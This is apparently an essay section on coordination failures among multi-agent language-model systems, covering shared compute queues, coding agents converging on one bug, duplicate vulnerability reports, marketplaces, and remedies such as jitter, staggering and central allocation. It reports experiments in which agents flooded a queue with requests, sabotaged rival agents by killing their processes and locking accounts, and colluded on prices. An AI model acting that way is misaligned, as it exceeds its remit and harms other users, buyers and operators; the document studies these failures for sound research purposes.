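Most of the evidence from real use concerns coding and bug hunting. For roads and marketplaces, the experiments with language-model agents were simulations.

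### Queues and shared compute

Compute queues look like the best candidate for this feedback. A service near its limit rejects extra requests, which gives the rejected agents a reason to try something else, and thousands of agents may follow the same retry rule. Anthropic already guards against a simpler kind of crowding in its coding agent, Claude Code. According to the documentation, many sessions would call Anthropic's servers at the same moment if scheduled tasks ran exactly on time, so the software shifts each task's start. That crowd would form because people like round times such as 9 a.m., not because anyone was repeating a choice that had worked before.

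Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test with a much worse failure. Agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, about one in 20,000. The agents were clearly alike and clearly got in each other's way. But an agent that made only one request a minute might have got even fewer slots than the rest, in which case frequent requests were each agent's best response to the others. Anthropic does not report how a slower agent would have done.

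Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, give enough detail to settle that question for a similar experiment. Five agents shared a server with 20 units of computing power (teraflops) per round. Each asked for between 2 and 8 units and did better work the more it received. If the requests added up to more than 20, the server multiplied every request by (20/total)², which gives these allocations:

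| Requests | Total | What each agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| All five ask for 4 | 20 | 4 |
| One asks for 8, four ask for 4 | 24 | 5.6 for the one, 2.8 for the others |
| One asks for 4, four ask for 8 | 36 | 1.2 for the one, 2.5 for the others |
| All five ask for 8 | 40 | 2 |

An agent always gets the most by asking for 8. Once the total exceeds 20, a larger request still raises an agent's allocation as long as it is smaller than the other four requests combined, which always total at least 8. An agent with a fixed rule of asking for its fair share would therefore get half as much as neighbours that ask for 8. This is a tragedy of the commons and the reverse of the illusion of control.

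Huang and colleagues tried three prompts. The first prioritized the agent's own work, the second prioritized staying within the limit, and the third gave both goals without ranking them. The server had to cut allocations under all three, though less under the second and third. Some agents never lowered their requests, even though they saw a report on the cuts after every round. The experiment was small, with five rounds and three repetitions per prompt, but the payoff rule alone would lead us to expect this result.

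### One agent per user, or one for everyone

Paliskara and colleagues studied a wider range of shared resources. Their comparison of a single coordinator with one agent per user gave the results below for Claude Opus 5, followed by Claude Sonnet 5, when the separate agents could exchange messages:

| Shared resource | Measure | Coordinator | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight token budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
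| Queue for merging code before a release | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% |

In a fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

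Agents chasing recent success did not obviously cause any of these large losses. In the token-budget case, much of the trouble was that many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four members to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Teams also spent tokens on jobs that never finished. Adding a lead agent and telling it to rank jobs by value raised the results above the coordinator's for groups of four and eight users.

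The personal assistants failed for a more mundane reason. The agent placing the order had almost always been sent the user's request, but the message had reached its context before checkout in only 47–67% of cases. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% honoured the request, compared with 46% when they reran them without the check. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better when agents couldn't message one another. Their success rate also rose from about 71% to 95% with stricter instructions to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from any caller and finish the booking before ending the call.

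The token budget meets the first condition, since tokens that one agent uses are gone for the others. Each night in the experiment was independent of the others, but a repeated version in which agents saw how the previous night's jobs had gone could produce the Minority Game's feedback.

### Coding agents that pick the same task

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini reports the clearest case of agents converging on one bug. In early 2026, 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. While many separate tests were failing, the agents could easily divide the work. Each agent claimed a task by creating a lock file, and any other agent that tried to claim the same task had to choose a different one.

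Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was effectively one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so having 16 agents didn't help.

The agents moved together from one bug to the next because they were reacting to the present state of the program, which showed all of them the same failure. From outside, this would look like synchronised switching, but the agents had no record of which kinds of task had recently been rewarded. Carlini's remedy changed what the agents saw without changing how they chose. In each test, an existing compiler handled a random selection of the kernel's files and the new compiler handled the rest, so different agents ran into different bugs.

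Agents can also make the same choices before they have any results to react to. Anthropic describes 30 agents that started work on a game at the same time. Eighteen of them gave their branch (a separate line of work on the code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When another group had to create something impressive, over half of the agents built either ray tracers or compilers, even though they could talk to one another.

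Identical agents don't always crowd into the same choices, however. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, a shared forum and 15 software projects to search for security flaws. The agents built their own tools and came to specialise in different kinds of flaw. With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for independent agents that were each assigned a place to look. This comparison overstates the group's advantage, because the group used about four times as many tokens and found roughly half of its flaws outside the areas assigned to the independent agents. Within those areas, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

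Some newer models avoid collisions by barely working together. In groups of up to 80 agents building a game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of conflicting changes that nobody merged. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but the typical agent kept largely to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of its changes. An agent that keeps to its own files is close to following a fixed rule, which evidently prevents much of the wasted work.

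Adapting to other agents can also go badly when their goals conflict. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. Each noticed that something was undoing its work and responded by sabotaging its rivals, such as by killing their processes or locking their accounts. An agent with a fixed rule of carrying on regardless might have done worse, because the others would have kept overwriting its work. The agents could end the conflict by talking, and 98% of the runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

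### Different people's agents, the same bug

In Carlini's project, one person ran all the agents. Security bug reports show the same convergence among people who have never met. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, a Linux kernel developer, who saw reports to the kernel's security list rise from two or three a week to between five and ten a day in about two years. By April 2026, the list was receiving duplicate reports every day, which had never happened before. Two people would find the same bug, sometimes with slightly different tools. According to TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*, the kernel's lead maintainer, Linus Torvalds, also complained of enormous duplication from people "finding the same things with the same tools". Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) lists duplicates among the burdens on curl, a widely used data transfer program.

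The kernel's maintainers have since changed their rules. In their new guide, quoted by Pogorelec (2026) in *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*, they warn that bugs found with AI "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day". Developers normally keep a serious bug secret until they have a fix, but fixes for AI-found bugs now go through the public process because secrecy protects nobody when several people already know.

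These reports establish the first and third conditions about as well as field evidence can. The second person to find a bug has mostly wasted the effort, and similar tools evidently lead people to the same bugs. It is much less certain that bug hunters follow recent success. People whose agents search the whole kernel would find the same bugs without knowing what others had recently found, and most could not have known while reports were private. When bugs are handled in public, all hunters see the same record, which could steer them away from known bugs or send them all to the part of the kernel where the last one was found.

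### Roads, chargers and markets

Route guidance meets the first condition whenever roads are near capacity, and the second if it relies on recent travel times. The provider determines whether it meets the third by choosing to send all its users down one road or divide them between two.

When agents schedule electric car charging, whether the feedback can arise depends on how electricity is priced. If the price is low at 2 a.m. every night, however many cars are charging, agents that all choose that hour may strain the local network, but each driver gets the low price and none would gain by ignoring their agent. If the price rises with demand and agents choose the hour that was cheapest last night, the crowd can move from hour to hour as it did between the two roads.

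A trading agent pays a higher price if it buys along with the crowd, as in the Minority Game, but profits if it buys just before the crowd does, as in the dollar game. Similar agents could therefore do well by buying whatever has recently gone up, and then lose money when they all try to sell. Proving that this had happened would require records of what each agent saw and did, and of how a fixed rule fared in the same market, but trading firms seldom publish such records. A fall in prices after many AI agents sold would not be enough, because the agents might all have reacted correctly to the same bad news.

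Sellers in an online marketplace can gain by copying one another. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same product at the same wholesale cost. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any channel, they read each other's prices on a public board and matched them to the penny. Huang and colleagues ran a similar market with three sellers and a cost of 10, in which the lowest price won the sale. They counted a run as collusion if prices kept rising or stayed at 15 or more, and four of 15 runs met that definition. In three of those four, the agents had a patient, profit-seeking persona.

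If all three sellers charge 15, each earns 5 on a third of the sales, which averages about 1.7 per sale in the market. A seller that cuts its price to 14 wins every sale and earns 4 on each until the others match it, after which each seller averages about 1.3. Sellers that react quickly to one another remove the reward for undercutting, so they profit from adapting while buyers pay higher prices. The Minority Game's feedback is more likely when sellers decide what to stock, because agents that all copy last month's bestseller have to divide its customers.

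### When agents should match

Adapting should help agents settle on shared conventions, such as a way of naming things, as it does in the majority game.

A codebase contains both kinds of choice. Agents should fix different bugs, but they have to agree on interfaces, the rules by which one piece of code calls another. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) tested pairs of coding agents with separate requirements. Some pairs had to agree on a shared interface, and others had to reconcile contradictory edits. In all seven combinations of model and software, one agent with both requirements succeeded more often than two agents working in parallel. Telling the two about each other and letting them talk helped only slightly. Agents often discussed the right topics but communicated badly and failed to act on what they heard.

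*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) also describes agents building related components without agreeing on how they should fit together. These agents adjusted to each other too little. A general instruction to pay more attention to what others are doing might therefore improve a project's interfaces but also send more agents to the same bug.

### A test with randomly assigned fixed rules

Behaviour such as crowding and waste can occur without the illusion of control, so a platform that suspects the illusion has to run an experiment to check. In the simplest one, the platform gives a random share of agents a fixed rule, leaves the rest alone and compares what the two groups earn. It should then repeat this with different shares, because the agents affect one another.

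The two-road game, in which a road carrying a share p of the drivers takes 20 + 80p minutes, shows what to expect. Suppose a share s of the agents never switch and toss a coin once to decide which road to keep. All the others switch together every day. The crowd's road then carries everyone except half of the fixed-rule agents, a share of 1 − s/2, so the average times are:

- **Switchers:** 20 + 80(1 − s/2) = 100 − 40s
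- **Fixed-rule agents:** 60, because they have the crowd with them on half of the days
- **Everyone:** 60s + (100 − 40s)(1 − s) = 100 − 80s + 40s²

| Share that never switches | Fixed-rule agents | Switchers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 60 | 96 | 92.4 |
| 25% | 60 | 90 | 82.5 |
| 50% | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| 75% | 60 | 70 | 62.5 |
| 100% | 60 | – | 60 |

When 10% of agents follow a fixed rule, their trips are 36 minutes shorter than the switchers' trips. The switchers also save four minutes, because fewer agents are switching. At 75%, the gap shrinks to ten minutes, although the average trip is 37.5 minutes shorter than when every agent switched. A platform that tested only the 75% share might conclude from the small gap that switching does little harm.

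An agent's owner can find out what changing the agent's rule would gain by comparing the groups at a single share. To find out what a policy for everyone would achieve, the platform has to compare different shares, which requires several separate copies of the environment, such as different cities, server clusters or weeks, with the share assigned to each at random.

The result also depends on how the fixed-rule agents choose their road. If they made up half of all agents and always took the same road, they would meet the switchers on it every other day, and both groups would average 80 minutes. The test would show no difference between them, even though everyone was losing an average of 20 minutes.

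A positive result can also be misleading. Suppose the crowd never moves, as happened when agents received a warning about congestion. Half of the fixed-rule agents then share the crowd's road and the other half have a nearly empty one, so they average 60 minutes while the crowd averages 100 − 40s. A crowd that switches every day would produce the same averages, but this crowd loses time because it fails to act on recent results.

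The platform could tell the two cases apart by assigning a third group, of just a few agents, to take whichever road was faster yesterday. With 10% of agents on fixed rules, this group would average about 96 minutes if the crowd switches daily and about 24 if it stays put. Following recent success is the problem only in the first case. The platform could also hide recent results from a random group of agents, provided that they don't all fall back on the same new habit.

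The formulas assume that the switchers keep behaving as before, but real agents may not. As the fixed-rule agents even out the traffic on the two roads, the switchers may see less reason to move. The average would then fall faster than in the table, and the test would detect this extra benefit.

The smaller the effect, the longer the test has to run. A gap of 36 minutes would be obvious within a couple of weeks. An advantage of 0.002 points per round, which Satinover and Sornette measured with a few optimising agents in the Minority Game, is much harder to detect. With payoffs of +1 and −1, it would take about two million independent rounds in each group to make the gap twice its standard error. Adding agents helps less than adding rounds or environments, because the results of agents on the same server tend to rise and fall together.

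Someone who controls only one agent can still run a small version of the test by tossing a coin each day to decide whether the agent follows its usual rule or the fixed one. This measures what the agent gains, but gives almost no evidence about what would happen if everyone changed.

### Jitter, staggering and central allocation

If the test shows that agents lose by moving together, the platform can spread out their actions without making any agent cleverer. For retries, the usual method is to wait longer after each failure and add jitter, a random change to the waiting time.

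The random part is essential. Suppose an outage cuts off 100 agents at once, and the service can accept ten requests a second once it returns. If every agent waits one second before its first retry, two before the next, then four and so on, the agents keep retrying together. Ten get through each time, so the last ten wait 1,023 seconds, or about 17 minutes, while the service sits idle between attempts. If each agent retries at a random moment in the next 20 seconds, about five arrive per second, and the service turns away fewer than one of the 100 on average.

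The drawback is that these agents wait ten seconds on average, about twice as long as with a perfect schedule, and an agent whose request failed for an unrelated reason waits unnecessarily. The right spread also depends on how many others are waiting, which an agent usually can't see. Jitter also doesn't reduce total demand, so it would not have fixed the queue that received 2.4 million requests. If an agent gets more slots by asking more often, the platform has to enforce the waiting time, because no agent has a reason to adopt it alone.

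Staggering limits how many agents can react at once. Suppose 60% of drivers are on the slower road. If they all move to the faster one, everybody ends up there. If only a random tenth of drivers may reconsider each day, the first road's share falls to 54% after one day and 48.6% after two. From then on, neither road carries more than 55% of the traffic, and the average trip takes at most 60.4 minutes. However, staggering also slows the response to real changes. If one road closed, almost half of its drivers would still be trying to use it a week later.

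A fixed offset is a simpler form of staggering. Claude Code's desktop version delays each scheduled task by a few minutes, always by the same amount for a given task. This keeps start times predictable, but tasks scheduled for the same time will collide every time if they have the same offset.

Jitter and staggering mostly change when agents act. A platform can change what they choose by randomising the choice itself, as the private numbers did for some models in the two-server study by Ezaki and colleagues, or by assigning the options centrally. Suppose 16 coding agents face 16 equally important bugs. If they all pick the most obvious one, they fix one. If each picks at random, they fix about 10.3 on average, and a central list would let them fix all 16. With 100 bugs to choose from, random picks would cover 14.9 on average, so central allocation adds little when tasks far outnumber agents.

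Allocation can be very simple. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* describes a script that directs each run of the agent to the next source file in the kernel, which stops it from finding the same flaw repeatedly.

But the division has to suit the work. *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) compared ways of dividing programming projects among agents. On one project with 375 tests, splitting the work by file passed 47 tests on average and cost $2.37, while doing it in sequence passed 59 and cost $1.80. Keeping closely connected files together passed 75 and cost $0.87. An allocator can also create duplicate work. When Huang and colleagues had one agent divide a report among three workers, all 18 trials had overlap. The overlap was among the worst when the task suited two workers, because the allocator gave the third something to do anyway.

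Coordination can also become a bottleneck. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes experiments at Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool. Agents first claimed tasks through a shared file with locks, but they held the locks too long or forgot to release them, and 20 agents slowed to the pace of two or three. Replacing the locks wasn't enough, because agents of equal rank avoided the hard tasks. Cursor did better with planning agents that created tasks and workers that each completed one, which let hundreds of workers share a codebase with few conflicts. A separate agent for checking and combining their work caused more delays than it prevented, so the team removed it.

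Central allocation also requires someone with the authority to allocate. Carlini and Lin could assign tasks because they ran all the agents. Nobody can tell all bug hunters which kernel file to search, and patients who share a clinic may not want one agent to read all their requests and decide who waits. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* found that giving each agent explicit ownership of part of the work recovered much of the lost performance, but concludes that this is not feasible in large-scale development.
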